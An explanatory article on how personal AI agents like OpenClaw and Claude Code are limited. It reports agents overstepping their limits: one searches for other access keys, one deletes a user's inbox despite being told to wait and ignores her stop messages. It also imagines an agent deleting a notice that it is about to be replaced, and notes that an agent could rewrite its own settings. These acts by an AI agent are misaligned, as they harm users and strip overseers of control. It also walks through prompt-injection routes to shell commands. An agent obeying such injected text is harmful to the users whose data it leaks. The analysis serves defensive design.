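# Autonomy and control in AI agents that act for a user, and the safeguards their default settings provide

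## What a personal AI agent is and how its actions can be limited

A personal AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for one person, such as reading mail, running commands, buying things and changing files. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent acts in the user's accounts or on the user's computer. The word "agent" has had many competing definitions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gathered 211 of them on Twitter and, in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation that the surrounding software makes available to the model, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file, and each use of a tool is an action.

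### The agent loop

Suppose a user types, "Clear my inbox. Archive the newsletters and draft answers to anything urgent." The software sends the model this request, along with some general instructions, the conversation so far and a list of the available tools. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself, but part of its text may be a request in a fixed format, here to search for unread mail. The software runs the search and adds the result, a list of 400 messages, to the conversation. The model then produces another request, perhaps to open six messages that look urgent, and the software carries it out. The cycle repeats until the model produces an answer without a tool request, such as a note that it has archived 212 newsletters and left five drafts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same cycle in its developer documentation and says that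 a quick question may take two or three turns, while a complex task can chain dozens of actions.

Since the model only requests actions and other software executes them, a program can refuse a request before it is executed. The loop continues after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and Anthropic notes that it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Developers can cap the number of turns or the money spent, but without a cap the agent runs until the model stops requesting actions.

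An agent can also lose instructions during a long task. Every message and tool result takes up room in the context window, the amount of text the model can work from at one time. When the window is nearly full, Anthropic's software replaces the older messages with a summary, which may leave out specific instructions from early in the conversation. If a user began with "leave anything from the school alone", the agent could be working without that instruction 300 messages later.

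### Authority and autonomy

The inbox agent's authority is what it can do: read, archive, delete and send email. Its autonomy is how much of this it does without asking. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make this distinction in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, though they call authority "agency", and illustrate it with two agents. One has only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, so it has little authority and a great deal of autonomy. The other has many powerful tools but consults its user before using them, so it has more authority and less autonomy than the first.

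Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Their main claim is that developers choose the level. With the same model, tools and computer, a developer can build an agent that checks in constantly or one that never does. They grant that capability may influence autonomy, but a capable agent can still be required to ask the user. If they are right, a vendor cannot explain an agent's independence by the quality of its model alone. A single level for a whole agent is a coarse measure, though, because a sensible user might let an agent read and archive messages freely but still want to see every outgoing message before it is sent.

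*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on how the tool works and how practical a rollback would be. A user can restore an archived newsletter in a second but can't take back a letter that has been sent. The user's approval determines who made the decision, but it doesn't make the action reversible.

### Four reasons an agent does harm

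An agent overreaches when it takes an action beyond what the user asked for or would have approved. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic about its coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action in its threat model and illustrates some of them with incidents from an internal log.

An agent may exceed its task while trying to help. One agent in the log hit a login error halfway through a job and began searching configuration files for other access keys without asking. Anthropic considers such behaviour hard to catch because it involves no hostile reasoning and looks like ordinary problem-solving, though it goes further than the user authorised.

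An agent may also misjudge what an action will affect. In one case, a user said "cancel my job", meaning a task on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Misjudgement and overeagerness can overlap. Anthropic classes the deletion of branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository as overeager, but traces it to a misread instruction.

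In a prompt injection attack, hackers hide instructions for an AI agent in websites, documents or emails, perhaps in text that a human reader cannot see (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI found an example while testing Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. In CyberScoop's account, an automated attacker planted an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's boss. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its contents as a command, and sent the resignation instead. The demonstration was internal, and no real employee resigned. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI trained the next version directly against such attacks, but said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

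That pessimism comes from how language models work. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a model does not inherently distinguish between instructions and data. The user's request and the attacker's email both reach it as text. Developers can train a model to give priority to the user or can label the email as data, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The NCSC therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can induce to misuse the authority it holds for someone else. Keeping strangers from messaging the agent is not enough protection either. The makers of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and reach through chat apps, warn that injection can arrive in any web page, email or attachment the agent reads, even if only its owner can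 message it.

The remaining possibility is that the model pursues a goal of its own. A hypothetical example is an agent that, while sorting mail, deletes a notice that its user is about to switch to a competing product. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic wrote of its own models that it did not "currently see this in practice", but that remark does not cover later models.

Anthropic concludes that the defence is to block the action, whichever of the four reasons on its list applies. This is a good argument for checking actions instead of trying to read intentions, but the available checks work better against some of the four reasons than others.

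### Five means of limiting an agent

Users and vendors can limit an agent with written instructions, permission prompts, standing rules, sandboxes and automatic reviewers. All of these except written instructions are enforced controls, meaning software outside the model applies the limit regardless of what the model writes.

Written instructions are sentences the model is supposed to follow, either in the conversation or in a file that the software loads each time. They are the most flexible of the five because a user can express almost any wish in them ("be brief with recruiters, never with my sister"). They can prevent many misunderstandings, but they cannot guarantee how the model will behave. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows. OpenClaw's documentation of May 2026 describes such guardrails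 as "soft guidance only". Injected text can directly conflict with them, and a summary may omit them.

With a permission prompt, the software holds an action until the user approves or refuses it. Claude Code's prompt shows the exact command before it runs, so a user who reads "delete 400 messages permanently" can refuse, whether the agent is overeager, mistaken or manipulated by an attacker. This protects users only if they read the prompt and understand it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, observes that people have to judge consequences such as spending or publishing from technical tool names that do not express them, and that a flood of requests encourages people to approve without looking. Claude Code also runs a fixed set of commands that only read files without a prompt, on the reasoning that reading changes nothing,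 although injected text can reach the agent through the files it reads.

With a standing rule, a user decides in advance how the agent should handle a kind of action, usually by allowing it, requiring the agent to ask each time, or forbidding it. For an email inbox, a user might allow archiving, require approval for sending, and forbid permanent deletion. Claude Code checks prohibitions first, then "ask" rules, then permissions, so a narrow permission cannot override a broad prohibition. A user can also create a standing permission by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" in an approval prompt. For a shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), that permission carries over to future sessions in the same project.

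Unlike the prompt, a rule works without anyone's attention, but it can only catch what its author described. In Claude Code, a rule for shell commands matches their text. A rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, does not match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary" around the program. A permission can also allow more than it appears to. If it covers a tool for launching other programs, it covers whatever the agent launches with that tool, including a command to delete everything in the folder. Yan points out that "ask" rules decide nothing beforehand. They return each action to the user, so they have all the weaknesses of the prompt.

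A sandbox, by contrast, is an environment in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, without evaluating individual actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands and every process they start. By default, these can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and they need approval to connect to a new internet domain. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit both file and network access. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could send out private keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox by altering files on the machine.

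A sandbox still works when the model is completely mistaken or compromised, which makes it the strongest of the five means within its boundary. But it does not prevent damage inside that boundary, and much of what a person cares about is outside it. Claude Code's sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in file tools or local connectors to outside services. An inbox is normally stored on a mail provider's server, and if the agent reaches it through such a connector, the sandbox protects the user's laptop but does not stop the agent from deleting all the mail. The five means can also weaken one another. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside, and a standing permission that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt.

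An automatic reviewer is a second model that allows or blocks actions in place of the user. It can compare an action with what the user asked for, so it can stop overreach that no rule covers, and it does not tire as a person does. Software outside the acting agent enforces the reviewer's decisions, but a language model makes them, so the reviewer misses some dangerous actions and blocks some harmless ones. Anthropic does not offer its own reviewer as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes actions.

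### Why the default matters

A product may include all five means of limiting an agent and still leave its user unprotected if they are switched off. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, was off by default as of October 2026. Users who never change the settings have only the protection provided by the default configuration, meaning the settings in force when the product is installed. Some users weaken their protection by changing the settings. Anthropic reports that many Claude Code users gave the agent blanket permissions for convenience, including rules that let it run any shell command.

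Defaults also change, so general statements about them soon go out of date. According to Anthropic's post on the automatic reviewer, Claude Code asks for approval by default before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic's later documentation describes a built-in default that can start a session with the reviewer handling approvals. The adjectives vendors use for their defaults don't help much. OpenClaw's *Security* page claimed "conservative defaults" in November 2026, but its examples mostly concern who can contact the agent rather than what the agent may do once contacted.

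Computer scientists at UT Austin teach that every permission system answers two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" These correspond to authority and autonomy. A fair comparison of products needs three more, about checks, reversal and who holds the switch:

1. What can the agent reach? The answer takes in files, accounts, money and network addresses. It also depends on who can reach the agent, since OpenClaw's makers warn that everyone who can message a shared agent can steer the same set of permissions.
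2. What does it do without asking? Reading, archiving, sending, spending and deleting each need their own answer.
3. What checks it? A written instruction alone means that no enforced control is present. A sandbox or a reviewer counts only if it is switched on and covers the action in question.
4. Can anyone stop it, or undo what it has done? A stop command is of little use if the agent works faster than its user can react, and Yan warns that human intervention may come too late once autonomous execution has begun.
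5. Who can change the setting? It may be the user, an employer's administrator or the vendor, who can alter a default in an update. It may even be the agent. Anthropic cautions that if a user turns off the sandbox's file limits and lets commands run unprompted, a command can rewrite Claude Code's own settings file and widen its access for the next run.

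## OpenClaw's default settings

The open-source assistant OpenClaw runs on its user's computer or a rented server and takes messages through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or iMessage. According to the dated list of names in Willison (2026), the project started in November 2025 as "warelay", a tool for sending and automatically answering WhatsApp messages. It became Clawdis in December, Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. By then its developers described it as a personal AI assistant.

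The gateway is the centre of an installation. It is a program that stays running on the user's machine, where it receives messages from the chat apps, runs the agent loop and sends back the replies. The user can manage it through a web page and pair it with other machines, such as a Mac, where it can then run commands.

The agent can run any shell command, read and write files, control a browser, use network services and send messages from the user's accounts. It keeps transcripts of past sessions on disk and can search its stored memory. It can also create scheduled jobs, and OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* notes that these keep running after the conversation that created them has ended. For example, if a user asks for a summary of new mail every morning, the agent will read text from strangers when the user may not be watching.

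### How the defaults changed during 2026

In January the maintainers tightened the default settings for who can reach the agent. The defaults for what the agent may do once someone has reached it were permissive in May and remained so in October.

| Setting | Earlier default | Latest default |
|---|---|---|
| Who can message the agent | Before v2026.1.8 (January 2026): possibly anyone, unless the user had listed approved senders | Since v2026.1.8: only senders the user has approved |
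| Login to the gateway | Before v2026.1.29 (30 January 2026): required only if the gateway accepted connections from other machines | Since v2026.1.29: required for every connection, though a later change lets users switch it off for their own machine |
| Network exposure | March 2026: reachable from the same machine only | September 2026: the same, except in a container, where the gateway listens on every network interface |
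| Sandbox | May 2026: off | October 2026: off unless the user configures it |
| Where commands run | May 2026: directly on the host computer | October 2026: the same |
| Approval of commands | v2026.5.7 (May 2026): none | October 2026: none |

Before v2026.1.8, a user who connected a Telegram bot and configured nothing else could have been running an agent that took instructions from any Telegram user. In the release notes, OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), the maintainers told people to update as soon as possible. From that version on, an unknown sender receives a short pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the user approves the sender. Users could restore the old behaviour with two settings.

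A login protects the gateway from people who connect to it directly instead of through a chat app. Anyone who connects this way can control the agent and read its history. According to the project's older documentation, a login was required only if the gateway accepted connections from other machines. The maintainers replaced that text in OpenClaw's *fix: require gateway auth by default*. In v2026.1.29, OpenClaw (2026) removed the "none" setting for logins and made the gateway refuse any connection without a password or a token, a long random string that works like a password. Users of Tailscale, a private networking service, could still log in with their Tailscale identity.

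The maintainers removed unauthenticated access in that release, but by mid-March users could again choose "none" for authentication. The setting works only for connections from the same machine, the setup prompts don't offer it, and the gateway logs a warning when it is on. If the user sets nothing, the gateway generates a token at startup, which is still a sound default because nobody ends up without a login by accident.

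The network default is also sound, with one exception. The gateway normally listens on the loopback address, which only programs on the same computer can reach. But according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, if the user leaves the setting blank and the gateway detects that it is in a container (a packaged environment often used to run server software), it listens on every network interface. This alone doesn't put the gateway on the internet, because the host machine still controls which ports are passed through, but the protection then depends on how someone started the container.

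None of these settings limits what the agent does with a message it has accepted. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, in the documentation shipped with v2026.5.7, calls running commands without approval "YOLO mode" and describes it as "the default host behavior unless you tighten it explicitly". The maintainers' security page of the same month calls this "intentional UX" for a trusted single user. The sandbox was opt-in, and the maintainers warned users not to assume that a command with no stated location still ran in it. The location by then defaulted to "auto", which meant the host computer whenever the sandbox was off.

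OpenClaw's no-approval mode can also override another product's safeguards. OpenClaw can use Anthropic's Claude through the Claude command-line program, which has its own permission prompts. When OpenClaw is in no-approval mode, it starts Claude with those prompts bypassed, according to the June edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. A user can therefore lose Claude's prompts without ever changing Claude's settings.

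At least one default became looser over the year. In May, OpenClaw scanned plugins (add-on code that runs inside the gateway) before installing them and blocked those with critical findings. By September, it no longer ran this scan. It warned users before installing plugins from an unfamiliar source and let them supply their own checking program.

### What "Default (Full Access)" means

The documentation of September 2026 refers to "Default (Full Access)", which sounds like the name of a mode. It is a label. In OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, the maintainers define four modes:

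- In "read-only" mode, the agent can read files in its working folder and cannot run commands on the host.
- In "guarded" mode, it can also write in that folder, and a person must approve any command that is not on an allowlist, a list of commands that may run without asking.
- In "workspace" mode, an automatic reviewer handles the commands that are not on the allowlist.
- In "full" mode, the agent has unrestricted access to files and nobody reviews its commands.

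"Default" means that the user has picked none of the four options, and the words in brackets describe the permissions that result from the other settings. For example, a user who has turned on prompts might see "Default (Guarded)". The maintainers state that "the default is full access" for a user who has set nothing and has no sandbox.

Choosing "full" explicitly requires administrator rights, yet a user who chooses nothing gets nearly the same permissions. The one difference is that a stricter approvals file on the host computer still limits the default, while an explicit choice of "full" overrides that file.

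In a spring blog post, *Safer Than YOLO*, OpenClaw's maintainers introduced an automatic command reviewer as a safer alternative to no-approval mode, which they called "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use". When a command is not on the allowlist, the reviewer receives the command and its arguments, the working folder, the names of environment variables and an analysis of the command's structure. It can approve a low-risk command for a single execution. Commands that are risky, ambiguous or impossible to parse go to a person, as do those the reviewer model doesn't respond to in time.

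That list does not include the user's request. The reviewer can judge whether a command looks dangerous, but it has little basis for judging whether the user wanted it. OpenClaw later gave it more power. According to the October documentation, the reviewer can refuse a command outright and tell the agent why, and three refusals in a row bring in a person.

"We are not changing the default today," the maintainers wrote in the post, adding that they would consider it if the reviewer proved useful. By July, OpenClaw was recommending the reviewer for coding agents under the heading "Recommended default", although users still had to type a command to turn it on. The maintainers had explained in the post that OpenClaw should protect people without taking away the operator's choice. But a protection that is on by default also leaves operators a choice, because they can turn it off. The January change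 to messages from strangers worked this way, and operators could restore the old behaviour by changing two settings.

### From an outside message to a command

Suppose a user has left the command and sandbox settings at their defaults and has asked for the daily summary of new mail. A stranger sends her an email that includes a paragraph addressed to the agent. OpenClaw's check on senders does not apply because the stranger has not messaged the agent through a chat app.

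The scheduled job starts in the morning, and the agent fetches the email. OpenClaw wraps outside text in markers that identify it as untrusted and strips character sequences that some self-hosted models could mistake for a change of speaker. These measures make the attack less likely to work but don't rule it out, and the maintainers warn that older and smaller models are much easier to manipulate. A recent model may well ignore the paragraph. Suppose this one treats it as part of the job and requests a shell command that sends a private file to an outside address.

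The gateway now checks the request against the command policy. The policy allows every command, so OpenClaw does not consult an allowlist, and prompts are off, so it does not ask anyone for approval. In this mode, it also does not check separately for disguised commands. The sandbox is off, so the command runs on the user's computer with the rights of the account that runs the gateway. The output returns to the model, the loop continues, and the user receives a summary of her mail.

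Her login token and the loopback address didn't prevent this, because the attacker never connected to the gateway. A permission prompt or the automatic reviewer could have stopped the command. So could a sandbox that blocked access to the private file. The maintainers also suggest having a second agent without powerful tools read outside text and pass a summary to the main agent. OpenClaw offered all of these options by the summer of 2026, but a fresh installation used none of them.

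### One trusted operator

The OpenClaw maintainers' guidance assumes that each gateway has one trusted operator, who decides how much to restrict the agent. The maintainers have never presented OpenClaw as safe to install and then leave unattended. Since early 2026 the setup notices have described it as "personal-by-default", and the maintainers tell users to lock down an installation before sharing it. By September OpenClaw's *Security trust model* also covered a team whose members trust one another. People who don't trust one another need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines.

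Security researchers who consider such agents insecure by default have often reported the consequences as vulnerabilities. OpenClaw's maintainers keep a list of findings that they normally close without action. According to OpenClaw's *Trust model*, the list includes any attack that relies on prompt injection alone and doesn't bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox. The email attack above is an example.

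Much of the dispute is about what counts as a vulnerability. The maintainers define it as a way to bypass a boundary that the software is supposed to enforce. This is a reasonable rule for sorting bug reports, since a developer can't fix a flaw in a restriction that the user chose not to set up. It works less well as a measure of the product's safety, because a default configuration with fewer boundaries offers fewer ways to bypass one. An agent with no limits on its commands could do a great deal of harm without having any vulnerability in this sense.

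The researchers' criticism about access was correct in early January 2026, when a misconfigured bot might have taken instructions from anyone. It was out of date by February, because OpenClaw then limited who could send messages, required a login and accepted connections only from the user's own machine unless configured otherwise. Their criticism about commands still applied in October.

OpenClaw's default settings follow only part of the maintainers' advice. The maintainers recommend deciding first who may talk to the agent and then where it may act. They also tell users to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage if it is. The defaults restrict who may talk to the agent, but they place almost no limit on where it may act or how much damage a manipulated model could do. The May security page advises users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it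 later, but a new user starts with full access and has to narrow it. The assumption of a trusted operator covers only who gives the agent orders, not whose text it reads.

The default still has some justification. People install OpenClaw to run things for them, often while they are away from the computer, and a scheduled job that waits for approval overnight gets nothing done. Since at least June, a command that needs approval has failed by default if OpenClaw cannot ask anyone. Some users already run the agent on a spare machine that holds nothing private, where prompts would add little protection. The default is much harder to justify on a laptop that holds the user's photographs, passwords and work.

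Users can check their setup with the command `openclaw security audit`, which looks for problems such as open chat groups, missing logins, exposed network ports, unsafe file permissions and permissive command settings. It also warns about unrestricted command execution, which is OpenClaw's default. In the May documentation, the maintainers describe this warning as a comment on the general posture, "not proof of a bug".

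The audit has a repair option that fixes some of the problems it finds. It closes open chat groups, hides sensitive data in logs and tightens file permissions. It does not change the command policy, so a user could accept every automatic repair and still have an agent that runs any command without asking. The maintainers also publish a stricter configuration for users to copy, called "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds". This configuration is close to the opposite of the default settings and blocks shell commands, file tools and automation. Users then turn tools back on one at a time.

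### Exposure to the internet

With the default network setting on an ordinary computer, the gateway should not be visible from the internet. If it is exposed, someone has usually widened the setting, run the gateway in a container with an open port, or put it behind a reverse proxy, a server that accepts outside connections and passes them on. If the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, a stranger's connection can appear to come from that machine and be trusted as if it were the owner's. In v2026.1.29, OpenClaw began treating such connections as remote when the requested address was not local, unless the user had declared the proxy as trusted. Docker, a common program for running containers, can also open ports that bypass a server's ordinary firewall rules.

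An internet scan can count the gateways that answer on a public address, but some of them will require a token and others may not, particularly those from before v2026.1.29. The count is therefore an upper limit on how many of the gateways the scan can detect are open to a stranger without a token. It also leaves out installations that an attacker can reach through email or a web page. OpenClaw reserves the public internet for "rare, high-risk deployments" and tells users never to forward a port directly to the gateway.

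Hiding the gateway does not rule out an attack from outside either. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw, found by researchers at DepthFirst in late January 2026, that let a malicious website steal a user's login token and take over the gateway after a single click. The project fixed the flaw in v2026.1.29, shortly before SecurityWeek reported it on 3 February. Requiring a login did not prevent this attack, because the stolen token was genuine.

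A default that many people share makes this kind of attack easier, because an attacker who writes one malicious email or web page doesn't need to know anything about a particular victim's setup. On every machine whose owner kept the default, a command that gets past the model will run without an approval prompt. The same email can therefore succeed on all of these machines that run a susceptible model, whereas it might fail on most machines if each user had chosen their own restrictions.

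The maintainers can also protect many people at once by changing a default, as they did when they stopped strangers from messaging the agent. But such a change reaches only those who install the new version, and OpenClaw generally keeps settings that users have already saved. The University of Toronto's notice advises turning off automatic downloads for software that updates through NPM, the package service that distributes OpenClaw, and reviewing each package first. This is a sensible protection against tampered updates, but it also delays safer defaults.

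### The five questions, answered for OpenClaw

These answers describe an installation on an ordinary computer in September and October 2026, with the default settings.

1. What can it reach? The agent can reach whatever the account that runs the gateway can reach, along with any paired machines and connected chat accounts. It can also read the transcripts of every other session on the gateway, including those of other users. OpenClaw confines its patch tool, which edits files, to the agent's working folder, but a shell command can change files elsewhere.

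2. What does it do without asking? It runs commands, changes files and schedules jobs. Turning on approvals would change less than a user might expect, because they apply to commands on the host computer. An agent that sends a message through a connected chat app isn't running such a command.

3. What checks it? Approved senders and the gateway login limit who can give it orders. The markers around outside text and the safety instructions that OpenClaw added to the model's prompt in v2026.2.1 are not enforced controls. No sandbox, permission prompt or automatic reviewer stands between the model and the shell.

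4. Can anyone stop it or undo what it has done? The user can stop a task or switch to a stricter mode halfway through. Neither reverses files the agent has already written or messages it has already sent, and a mode change does not roll back commands that have already started. Scheduled jobs carry on after the chat that created them, so the user has to cancel those separately.

5. Who can change the settings? The operator can, and the maintainers can change the defaults in an update. The agent has some power over them too. In May, OpenClaw let the agent's settings tool alter only a short list of options and refused to let it touch the approval settings. By September the agent had to submit lasting changes to the gateway as specific requests, and under the default permissions the gateway applied permitted ones without a prompt. The shell offers a way around that procedure. OpenClaw keeps its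 settings in a file that belongs to the user's account and changes them with ordinary typed commands, so an agent with unrestricted use of the same account could presumably rewrite them itself.

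## The inbox deletion of February 2026 and the limits of written instructions

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email after she had told it to wait for her approval. By 5 March the post had close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026). It drew much of this attention because her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. The case is also useful because, as far as anyone can tell from her account, a written instruction was the only safeguard against the agent deleting her mail.

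### What Yue reported

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and wrote to it from her phone. After it had worked well for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox", she moved on to a real one. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail in some of her other accounts when she asked it to check this inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to".

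The agent began deleting anyway. Willison (2026) describes the screenshot Yue posted of the agent running shell commands to search and clear a Gmail account. In a comment, the agent called one command the "nuclear option", which meant trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, with another comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue ran to the Mac mini and stopped all the running programs by hand.

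Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. The agent answered that it did, and that it had violated the instruction, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it also apologised and wrote a rule into its memory to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and blamed her overconfidence after weeks without trouble.

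### How much rests on her word

Nearly all the evidence for the incident comes from Yue herself, because the many press reports retell her posts, her replies to other users and her screenshots. *Incident 1542* (2026), the AI Incident Database's entry, cites a single press article. PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that none of it happened, since Yue never tried the word "stop" alone. That is a weak reason for doubt, because people in a panic type whole sentences and Yue had little to gain from a story in which she looks careless.

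The screenshot is decent evidence of the commands and the ignored messages, but much weaker evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Yue herself wasn't sure of the reason.

Nobody has established how much mail she lost. Her two main posts don't give a number. TechBriefly (2026) put it at more than 200 emails and Windows Central at hundreds, while Goldman (2026) wrote in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent had deleted her entire inbox. The AI Incident Database records only that the agent "attempted" to delete mail. Tom's Hardware describes the mail as personal, but IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes it as professional correspondence. A few hundred personal messages is a fair guess.

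### How compaction can drop an instruction

Yue said the real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her instruction. Compaction, described earlier, summarises older messages to make room in a nearly full context window.

Suppose, for illustration, that the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and each email takes up 500. In Inspect, the software that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models, compaction starts by default when the window is 90% full, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. The agent would reach that threshold after about 360 emails, whereas a test inbox of 50 would fill only an eighth of the window. Yue may therefore have learned almost nothing about this risk from her weeks of success, because the test never reached the point where the failure occurs.

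When the conversation reaches the threshold, the software has the older turns summarised. OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* explains that later requests to the model contain this summary plus the recent messages, which stay intact. This works against the user, because her instruction came at the start of the job and is summarised, while the latest batch of email listings is kept word for word.

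The summary might then read, "The user wants old mail cleared from this inbox. The keep list is done. Continue with messages from before 15 February." This looks fine at a glance, but it omits the instruction to wait, which made the task safe. On the next turn, the model therefore requests the first deletion. The full conversation remains on disk, as OpenClaw's *Compaction* points out, but the model works from what it receives. Neither the user nor the agent gets a warning that the instruction is missing.

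Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, cites a finding that removing a single sentence about the scope of a task raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1%. This also supports the use of written instructions, since the agent always stayed in scope when the sentence was there. Even without it, the agent kept to the task in most cases.

Compaction is a plausible cause in Yue's case, but two details leave other causes possible. She had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's instruction files, but said she might have missed one. The agent also said that it remembered her instruction. This seems to conflict with her account but doesn't refute it, because her question may have reminded it, or it may have looked up the old conversation. A model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is newly written text and shouldn't be read as a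 log. The compaction summary, which OpenClaw saves in the session transcript, would be better evidence than either Yue's memory or the agent's.

Several measures make such a loss less likely. Tom's Hardware notes that rules in the agent's memory file survive compaction, and Yue's agent put its new rule there afterwards. OpenClaw's later documentation describes an automatic reminder for the agent to save important notes before compacting. In Inspect, developers can specify what the summary should preserve. The first two measures work only if the user or the agent recognises that a sentence is important before compaction removes it.

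### What read-only access would have changed

Yue could instead have given the agent read-only access to the inbox, which mail providers such as Google offer. The provider's server then refuses any request from the agent to archive or delete a message. Compaction doesn't affect this limit, because the limit isn't part of the conversation. It would also have stopped the agent from deleting messages in response to a leftover "be proactive" instruction or a stranger's email telling it to clear the inbox.

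Read-only access would have caused her almost no inconvenience at this stage of the job, because she had asked for suggestions and an agent can make those without being able to change anything. The inconvenience would have come later, once she had approved a list of 300 messages and had to either delete them herself or grant wider access for a while. Her other accounts would also have needed separate settings, since the agent was supposed to archive mail there. Read-only access also does not keep mail private, because an agent that can read a message and run shell commands may be able to send the text elsewhere.

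A permission prompt would have suited the second stage better. The agent was deleting mail through shell commands, so requiring approval for them would have shown Yue the first one before it ran. OpenClaw does not require this approval by default.

### Why the stop messages didn't work

After the incident, another user told Yue on X that she could have aborted the run by sending the word "stop" alone, repeated if several tasks were waiting. OpenClaw enforces this control in software. It compares an incoming message with a fixed list of phrases and aborts the run if the whole message matches one of them, without leaving the decision to the model. None of Yue's three messages seems to have been on the list.

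A message that isn't on such a list is treated as ordinary conversation and may arrive too late to stop the agent. The model receives new text only when the surrounding software sends the next request, and some software holds incoming messages until the current job is finished. If the message does arrive between two actions, the model processes it along with everything else in its context and may carry on anyway. A shell command that has already started doesn't need the model to keep running, so one that deletes mail in a loop continues until it finishes or someone ends the process. Yue's screenshot isn't enough to tell which of these happened to her, but killing the processes works in every case.

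In v2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and stop words in other languages to its list of stop phrases, and began to accept punctuation at the end. Two of Yue's three messages would now work. The third, "Stop don't do anything", might well fail, because OpenClaw still requires the stop phrase to be the entire message.

This strictness keeps a request like "stop the shoe shop's newsletters" from aborting the agent. But users shouldn't have to know an exact phrase to stop their own software. Looser matching would be the safer choice even if it caused some unwanted aborts, because an unwanted abort wastes a few seconds, while a missed one may lose the user her inbox.

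### Security rules in 481 CLAUDE.md files

Software developers can partly prevent instructions from being lost by writing lasting rules for Claude Code in a file named CLAUDE.md. The program loads this file in each session, so nobody has to repeat the rules in the chat. Yan's study assesses the protection these rules offer by examining how many of them Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce.

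Yan searched the code-sharing site GitHub on 14 August 2026 and kept 481 public projects with an English CLAUDE.md file of at least 500 characters. A program split the files into lines and sentences and picked out those with words such as "must", "never" or "ask before", which left 4,661 candidates. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 then classified each candidate, first by whether breaking the rule could cause a security or privacy harm, and then by whether any of Claude Code's documented controls could enforce the rule without extra code. A control counted only if it covered the whole rule, including the action, its target, the condition that makes the action wrong and the person who must approve it. Controls that would also block many safe actions didn't count.

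The model classed 870 candidates as security rules and found a matching control for 144 of them, or 16.6%. Two security practitioners then labelled 180 candidates without seeing the model's answers or each other's. Yan drew 60 from each of the model's three groups (no security rule, a security rule without a match, a security rule with a match) and weighted the results by group size. After the practitioners settled their disagreements under the strict standard, the estimated share of security rules with a matching control fell to 4.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 6.7%.

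The model had caught every match that the practitioners accepted, but they accepted only about 35% of the matches it reported. It repeatedly made the mistake of counting a match when a rule named a command, file or web address that Claude Code could block, even if no permission rule could express the rest of the sentence. Yan had told it to count doubtful cases as matches, which may have added to the error.

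The rejected matches were of four kinds:

- Some rules depend on a condition. "Run npm publish only when cutting a release" allows a command for uploading a software package on some occasions and forbids it on others, but a permission rule sees the same command each time.
- Others concern content, such as "never commit secrets". A permission rule can match the command that saves the work, but it can't inspect the work for passwords.
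- A third kind turns on what an action means or on the state of a system. One developer wrote that a program may read a certain database field but never write to it, and a rule about file paths has no way to express that.
- The last kind is about where data goes. "Only LLM API calls leave the network" permits traffic for one purpose, whereas a list of allowed addresses takes no account of purpose.

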